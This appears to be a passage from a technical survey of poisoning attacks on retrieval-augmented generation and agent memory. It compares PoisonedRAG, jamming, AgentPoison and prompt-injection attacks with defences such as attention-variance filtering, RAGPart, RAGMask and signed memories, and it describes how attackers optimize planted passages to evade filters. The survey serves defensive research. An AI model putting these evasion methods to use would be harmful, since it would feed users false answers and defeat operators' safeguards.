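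GraphRAG systems similarly rewrite text by having an LLM extract the entities and relations from each document and describe them in its own words. Liang and colleagues note that this step often paraphrases or cuts off the optimized prefix of a white-box PoisonedRAG passage, which removes the part that a perplexity filter could detect. The rewriting also weakened the black-box form. On questions that require several facts, PoisonedRAG succeeded 88.4% of the time against ordinary retrieval and 57.6% against GraphRAG. But the attack that falsifies shared relations succeeded on 89.2% of the same kind of question, since a false relation in plain language survives the rewriting.

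### Looking at influence instead of text

*Through the Stealth Lens* (Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues, 2025) argues that naturally worded attacks can still be detected. If one planted passage among ten changes the answer, it must influence the model more than the other nine do. A defender could therefore look for an unusually influential passage.

They define stealth through a game. A referee picks a question and a false answer, and retrieves k clean passages. The attacker knows the whole system and may add up to ε × k passages, where ε is the attacker's share of the results. With k = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is one passage. The referee then shows the defender the question and two sets of results, one clean and one corrupted, in random order. The defender has to say which one is corrupted, and its advantage is

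advantage = | P(correct guess) − ½ |

An attack is τ-stealthy if no defender with realistic computing power can get an advantage above τ. For a perfectly stealthy attack, τ is zero because the defender can do no better than guessing at random.

The defender in their experiments measures influence by attention, the weights with which a language model draws on earlier tokens as it writes each new one. Let A[i, j] be the weight that token i of the answer gives to token j of the input, averaged over all parts of the model that compute such weights. For a passage z,

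score(z) = Σᵢ Σⱼ A[i, j]

where i runs over the answer and j over the tokens of z. One version counts all of the passage's tokens, and others count only the five or ten that receive the most attention. Dividing each score by the total for all retrieved passages gives the passage's share of attention, in per cent. The defender picks the set in which these shares vary more.

This defender was right 83% of the time on average, an advantage of 0.33. Against PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions, it was right 54 to 79% of the time, depending on the model and the number of tokens counted. The game is also easier than real use, because the defender knows that exactly one of the two sets is corrupted and can compare them for the same question. A working system gets only one set, which may or may not be corrupted.

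### The Attention-Variance Filter

Choudhary and colleagues built the Attention-Variance Filter to put this idea into practice. It computes the variance of the attention shares and, if the variance exceeds 26.2, removes the passage with the largest share. It repeats this until the variance no longer exceeds 26.2 or it has removed a fraction ε of the passages. At ε = 0.1, it removes at most one passage in ten.

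If ten passages receive equal attention, each gets 10% and the variance is zero. If one passage gets 28% and the others get 8% each, the variance is (18² + 9 × 2²) / 10 = 36, and the filter removes the first passage. If it gets 22% and the others share the rest equally, the variance is 16 and the filter keeps it. A single passage can therefore attract about a quarter of the attention before the filter removes it.

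The table gives results for one PoisonedRAG passage among ten, with the filter counting all tokens. RealtimeQA consists of questions about recent news, and the table uses its open-ended form. Accuracy is the share of correct answers without an attack. GPT-4o doesn't expose its attention weights, so its results use weights from running Mistral-7B on the passages.

| Model | Dataset | Attack success: no filter (%) | Attack success: filter (%) | Accuracy: no filter (%) | Accuracy: filter (%) |
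|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | RealtimeQA | 23.4 | 8.6 | 72.0 | 64.0 |
| Mistral-7B | Natural Questions | 9.2 | 4.0 | 62.0 | 58.0 |
| Llama 2 | RealtimeQA | 17.2 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 56.0 |
| Llama 2 | Natural Questions | 5.8 | 3.6 | 59.0 | 54.0 |
| GPT-4o | RealtimeQA | 26.6 | 9.2 | 69.8 | 63.0 |
| GPT-4o | Natural Questions | 5.2 | 1.6 | 61.2 | 55.8 |

The filter cut the attack's success by more than half in most tests, but it lowered accuracy by 4 to 8 points without an attack. Most questions in a real system are not under attack, so the lost correct answers could easily outnumber the prevented false ones. On Natural Questions with Llama 2, the filter reduced accuracy even during the attack, from 56.8% to 51.8%. It worked much better against planted commands that tell the model what to answer, cutting that attack's success from 88.2% to 5.0% on RealtimeQA with Llama 2.

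Part of the accuracy loss comes from the threshold, which Choudhary and colleagues set one standard deviation above the average variance of clean results. About 16% of clean result sets would exceed it if the variances were normally distributed. They accept this because losing one passage rarely changes the answer when most of the others are clean and relevant. Losing a passage matters more when only one contains the answer, since the model should then give that passage most of its attention.

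The argument also requires planted passages to be a minority, and Choudhary and colleagues limit their claim to cases where ε is below one half. In the original PoisonedRAG tests, nearly all of the five retrieved passages were planted, so they could agree with one another and share the attention evenly. This is partly why the attack succeeded on 97% of Natural Questions targets in those tests but on less than 10% here. An attacker who can fill most of the results avoids the contrast that the filter needs.

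### Attackers who know the attention filter

Choudhary and colleagues then attacked their own filter. They started from a PoisonedRAG passage and revised it to minimize

L = L_answer + λ × variance

where L_answer is low when the model gives the false answer, the variance is that of the attention shares, and λ is 0.1. For the revisions they used GCG and another jailbreak method, AutoDAN.

The revised passages produced the false answer for 10 to 35% of questions, averaging 22%. Each test had only 20 questions, so one question accounts for five percentage points. The tests also overrepresented questions on which an earlier attack had worked, so these rates are not directly comparable with those in the table. They do show that a passage can control the answer without receiving enough attention to trigger the filter.

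This attacker needs far more than a PoisonedRAG attacker, including the model's weights and the clean passages that will appear beside the planted one. In the slowest setting, each question took just over five hours on average on a high-end graphics processor. The experiment also placed the passage directly among the results, so it didn't test whether the retriever would still return it after the changes. GCG chooses tokens without regard to fluency, so its revisions would probably make a passage easier for a perplexity filter to catch.

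### A signal that appears only when the system answers

Unlike perplexity, attention shares exist only after a user has asked a question, the retriever has returned results and a model has begun to answer. An operator can't use them to scan a store overnight without simulating questions and generating answers. The filter also removes a planted entry only from the results, so the entry stays in the store and can be retrieved again, although an operator could log the removed passages and review those that recur.

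Like MEMSAD, the filter may also mistake a useful memory for a planted one. When only one memory answers a question, it is likely to dominate the reply whether it is true or false. Choudhary and colleagues tested the filter on questions for which a web search or Wikipedia usually returns several relevant passages, but a store of personal memories may hold only one.

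## Side-by-side benchmarks and evidence from use

Error rates from separate studies are hard to compare because the studies used different scoring models, thresholds, corpora and attacks. Attack success rates can also differ widely, even for the same attack on the same dataset. In Zou and colleagues' tests, black-box PoisonedRAG produced the false answer for 97% of the targeted Natural Questions queries. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) report 62% in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, although the retriever returned the planted passages about as often. The difference probably comes from the models that wrote the answers and how each study judged those answers.

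### Thirteen attacks on one test bed

Zhang and colleagues' RAG Security Bench (RSB) covers 13 attacks, seven defences and 15 datasets. Seven of the attacks are meant to make the system give a false answer chosen by the attacker, three to make it refuse a particular question, and three to make it refuse any question that contains a trigger. RSB uses AgentPoison to cause refusals, although Chen and colleagues designed it to cause harmful actions.

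The table shows each attack's percentage success rate on Natural Questions without any defence. It also covers two expanded versions of the dataset, to which Zhang and colleagues added a medium or large number of passages containing the correct answers.

| Attack | Aim | Needs the retriever's weights | Original | Medium expansion | Large expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | False answer | No | 62 | 11 | 3 |
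| PoisonedRAG, white-box | False answer | Yes | 64 | 15 | 5 |
| Prompt injection, black-box | False answer | No | 94 | 16 | 8 |
| Prompt injection, white-box | False answer | Yes | 97 | 14 | 10 |
| Su and colleagues' gradient search | False answer | Yes | 51 | 4 | 0 |
| CorruptRAG-AS | False answer | No | 89 | 14 | 0 |
| CorruptRAG-AK | False answer | No | 88 | 50 | 20 |
| Jamming, injected instruction | Refusal | No | 85 | 3 | 2 |
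| Jamming, text written by an LLM | Refusal | No | 87 | 5 | 4 |
| Jamming, optimized text | Refusal | No | 59 | 1 | 1 |
| AgentPoison | Refusal on trigger | Yes | 99 | 5 | 3 |
| BadRAG | Refusal on trigger | Yes | 35 | 1 | 1 |
| Phantom | Refusal on trigger | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Zhang and colleagues report that a group of detection methods, including perplexity and norm filters, had a negligible effect on most types of attack. Defences that changed the prompt or the retrieval process helped against refusals but did little against false answers. A hybrid defence that combined detection with other changes did best but still stopped only part of the damage.

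The choice of attacks helps explain why detection did poorly. Seven of the 13 attacks need no access to the retriever, so they don't use its gradients and have no particular reason to produce long embeddings. One of the seven, optimized jamming, searches for its text by trial and error, which may leave improbable tokens. The other six mostly insert ordinary sentences or instructions, which tend to pass a perplexity filter. Both filters would probably have done better in a benchmark of only gradient-based attacks.

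RSB also found retrieval by inner product more vulnerable than retrieval by cosine similarity, as Ben-Tov and Sharif had.

A benchmark can mislead when the attack passages it includes are rarely retrieved. Phantom's passages took most of the retrieval slots available to them in Kim and colleagues' tests on Contriever-ms, but in RSB the retriever almost never returned them on any dataset. A filter that examines retrieved passages would have almost nothing to detect there, so a perfect detection rate against Phantom in RSB would be very weak evidence that the filter works.

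### More correct passages as a defence

Adding correct passages reduced the success of most attacks far more than the detection filters did. With the medium expansion, black-box PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 62% to 11%. The larger corpus that Zou and colleagues tried gave almost no protection, but the passages added in RSB answer the targeted questions and compete directly with the poisoned passages for places in the results.

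CorruptRAG-AK held up best, with a success rate of 47 to 66% on the five medium expansions. CorruptRAG-AS succeeded only 5 to 18% of the time in Zhang and colleagues' results, yet they name it as the attack that stays strong in these conditions, so they may have confused the two versions.

False alarms therefore affect security as well as accuracy. If a filter removes two genuine passages about a question and misses the planted one, the planted passage faces less competition than it would without the filter. GMTP's losses on MS MARCO suggest this could happen often where few genuine passages answer each question.

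### RAGPart and RAGMask

Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025), in *RAGPart & RAGMask*, compared perplexity filtering and paraphrasing with two defences of their own. Their attacker adds text to a document unrelated to a query to get it retrieved, as a dishonest seller might to make a product appear in unrelated searches. They used 512 queries and chose three unrelated documents at random for each. An attack counts as successful if at least one planted document reaches the results, whatever the LLM then does with it.

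Two of the attacks use HotFlip, one putting all the optimized tokens in a single block and the other spreading them through the document. Another attack pastes the query into the document. The last, AdvRAGgen, trains a language model to paraphrase the document so that it keeps its meaning but moves closer to the query, and penalizes the model for copying the query's words.

The table gives results for Natural Questions. Success rates are averages over four retrievers (Contriever, ANCE, multilingual E5 and GTE Large), and perplexities are ranges over the same four. Clean documents have a perplexity of 143.

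| Attack | GPT-2 perplexity | Success: no defence (%) | Success: RAGPart (%) | Success: RAGMask (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip, one block | 113 to 5,726 | 44.0 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| HotFlip, spread out | 392 to 12,021 | 40.3 | 3.3 | 5.5 |
| Pasted query | 119 | 70.5 | 1.3 | 6.3 |
| AdvRAGgen | 74 | 80.3 | 5.3 | 6.8 |

Perplexity detects most of the HotFlip documents, but both kinds of readable attack have lower perplexity than clean text. Spreading out the optimized tokens would help them pass a comparison of a document's two halves, but it raised whole-text perplexity on every retriever, probably because scattered tokens disrupt more of the surrounding text.

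The lowest HotFlip figure, 113, comes from multilingual E5 and is below the clean score, but the search may have stopped too early. Pathmanathan and colleagues limited it to 30 steps, and on E5 it succeeded for only 18% of queries. In a smaller test, the success rate rose from 16% after 30 steps to 90% after 100. Documents from the longer search may well have higher perplexity.

Pathmanathan and colleagues report these perplexity figures without a threshold or a false positive rate. They also give the same clean score, 143, for Natural Questions and for FiQA's financial posts, which is unlikely to be right for both. On FiQA, HotFlip documents built against GTE Large scored 113, so a perplexity filter might catch them if clean posts score 60, but not if they score 143.

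The paraphrasing defence used Llama 3.3 70B to rewrite each document before retrieval. This worked well against HotFlip but failed against pasted queries and AdvRAGgen. Similarly, Mem0's rewriting stopped AgentPoison's exact wording but not InjecMEM's broad wording. Paraphrasing also takes a lot of compute, since a 70-billion-parameter model would have to rewrite all 2.7 million documents in the Natural Questions corpus.

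### Hiding tokens and averaging fragments

RAGMask retrieves more documents than it needs. In each document, it hides each short run of tokens in turn and recomputes the document's similarity to the query. If hiding a run lowers the similarity by δ or more, RAGMask deletes that run. It then reranks the documents using the remaining text.

Suppose a document has a similarity of 0.80 and δ is 0.05. Hiding one run of tokens lowers the similarity to 0.78, so the run stays. Hiding another lowers it to 0.60, so RAGMask deletes it, and the document probably drops out of the results. Unlike GMTP, RAGMask doesn't consider how probable the tokens are, so it can remove a pasted query that reads well. It can also remove the words that make a genuine document relevant.

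RAGPart splits each document into five fragments and embeds them separately. It then averages the embeddings in each of the ten possible sets of three fragments, runs a search with each set, and returns the documents that come up most often. If a planted fragment has an inner product of 0.9 with the query and the other four fragments each have 0.1, every average that includes the planted fragment scores (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.37, so a genuine document whose fragments all score 0.5 ranks higher.

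The same averaging hurts a genuine document that answers the question in one sentence and discusses something else in the rest. Without a defence or an attack, the four retrievers found at least one relevant document for an average of 74% of Natural Questions queries. RAGPart lowered this to 49% and RAGMask to 61%. With RAGPart, a third of the successful searches fail, though Pathmanathan and colleagues call the loss minimal. The RAGMask figures may mix two settings, because the accuracy results list a mask of one token and the attack results list a mask of ten.

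The value of δ determines how much accuracy RAGMask loses. The next table shows its results against AdvRAGgen on FiQA with a ten-token mask. Retrieval accuracy is the share of queries for which the retriever found a relevant document.

| δ | Attack success (%) | Retrieval accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 95 | 74 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 66 |
| 0.05 | 28 | 73 |
| 0.1 | 49 | 74 |
| 0.5 | 57 | 74 |

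At δ = 0.05, RAGMask reduces accuracy very little but lets through 28% of attacks. The 57% attack success rate in the last row is odd. Hiding ten tokens will rarely lower the similarity by 0.5, so RAGMask should delete almost nothing and about 95% of attacks should succeed. The lower rate suggests that something else in the test had changed.

Neither defence is meant to catch a false document on the right subject. Pathmanathan and colleagues give the example of a document that says Mount Everest is in Spain. The document is false but relevant to a question about where the mountain is. They argue that a defence has to deal with such a document when the LLM writes the answer. The two defences' success rates therefore don't apply to passages like PoisonedRAG's false answers.

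### Attackers who respond to the defence

A benchmark can rank defences against a fixed set of attacks, but the ranking may change once attackers know which defence they face. Google DeepMind drew a similar distinction, finding baseline filters for Gemini promising against attacks that don't adapt.

Pathmanathan and colleagues argue that an attacker could beat RAGPart only with unusually long embeddings, which a defender could detect. But an attacker could make several fragments relevant to the query, so that their average embedding scores well without being unusually long. Repeating the relevant text might weaken RAGMask too, since hiding one copy would leave the others. None of the four attacks in the comparison used either defence to guide its search, so their low success rates don't show whether the defences would withstand attacks designed to evade them.

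The preprint *SMSR* compares defences for an agent's memory. Its author, Tarun Sharma, wrote three simple filters: a list of banned keywords, a rough measure of entropy and a score for unusual meaning. Planted entries that read like fluent company policy got past all three and produced the false answer in every test. Better versions of these filters might catch more.

Sharma also claims to prove that no fixed filter can guarantee protection if it judges entries only by their content. Sharma assumes that fluent text exists close to any query in embedding space, and concludes that an attacker can always write a relevant entry that contains a false claim. The theorem can't hold as stated, because a filter that rejects every entry also blocks every attack. The proof shows that the planted entry will be similar to the query, but not that the filter will accept it. More plausibly, any filter loose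 enough to accept useful answers will also accept some false ones.

SMSR's own defence checks where an entry came from. The memory system signs each entry it writes with a secret key and ignores any entry without a valid signature. This cut the success rate of entries inserted directly into the database from 93–100% to zero. A signature doesn't help when the agent itself saves the attacker's text, so SMSR also runs the LLM several times on random subsets of the retrieved memories and takes a majority vote. In a test where the agent wrote the planted entry, the full defence reduced the attack's success rate from 65.3% to 5.3%. The extra runs mean each answer takes more compute. Accuracy on clean queries was 85% with both parts of the defence.

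### Guidance and products

*LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, from the Open Web Application Security Project (OWASP), lists insiders, prompts, unverified data providers and the data used to fill a store as possible sources of poisoning. Its first recommendation is access control that gives users only the permissions they need and keeps different groups' data strictly separate. *Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, a summary of the same risk by the security company Cobalt, also recommends validating data and its sources.

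A perplexity or embedding screen could be part of that validation. Access control can't replace it entirely, because an assistant may have permission to read an email or web page that contains an attacker's text. But a company that can restrict who adds documents to its store can block many planted passages, even fluent ones.

Some vendors document related tools. NVIDIA's perplexity checks screen prompts rather than stored documents, while Cisco's scanner examines the index. Elastic, a search software company, describes dashboards and alerts for model poisoning in its *Guide to the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs*. This monitoring is broader than scoring each stored passage.

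Documentation of this kind shows that an operator can obtain the tools, but not that the tools have caught an attacker. The detection rates in RSB, the RAGPart and RAGMask tests, and Cisco's tests all come from attacks that researchers staged, and the MS MARCO corpus that Cisco audited contained no planted hubs.

Microsoft's 50 prompts are closer to evidence from real attacks, but Microsoft found them in email links rather than by scoring saved memories. A perplexity filter would probably pass a request to remember a company as a trusted source, because the request is ordinary English. A simple search for instructions to remember something might work better, at least until the companies changed their wording.
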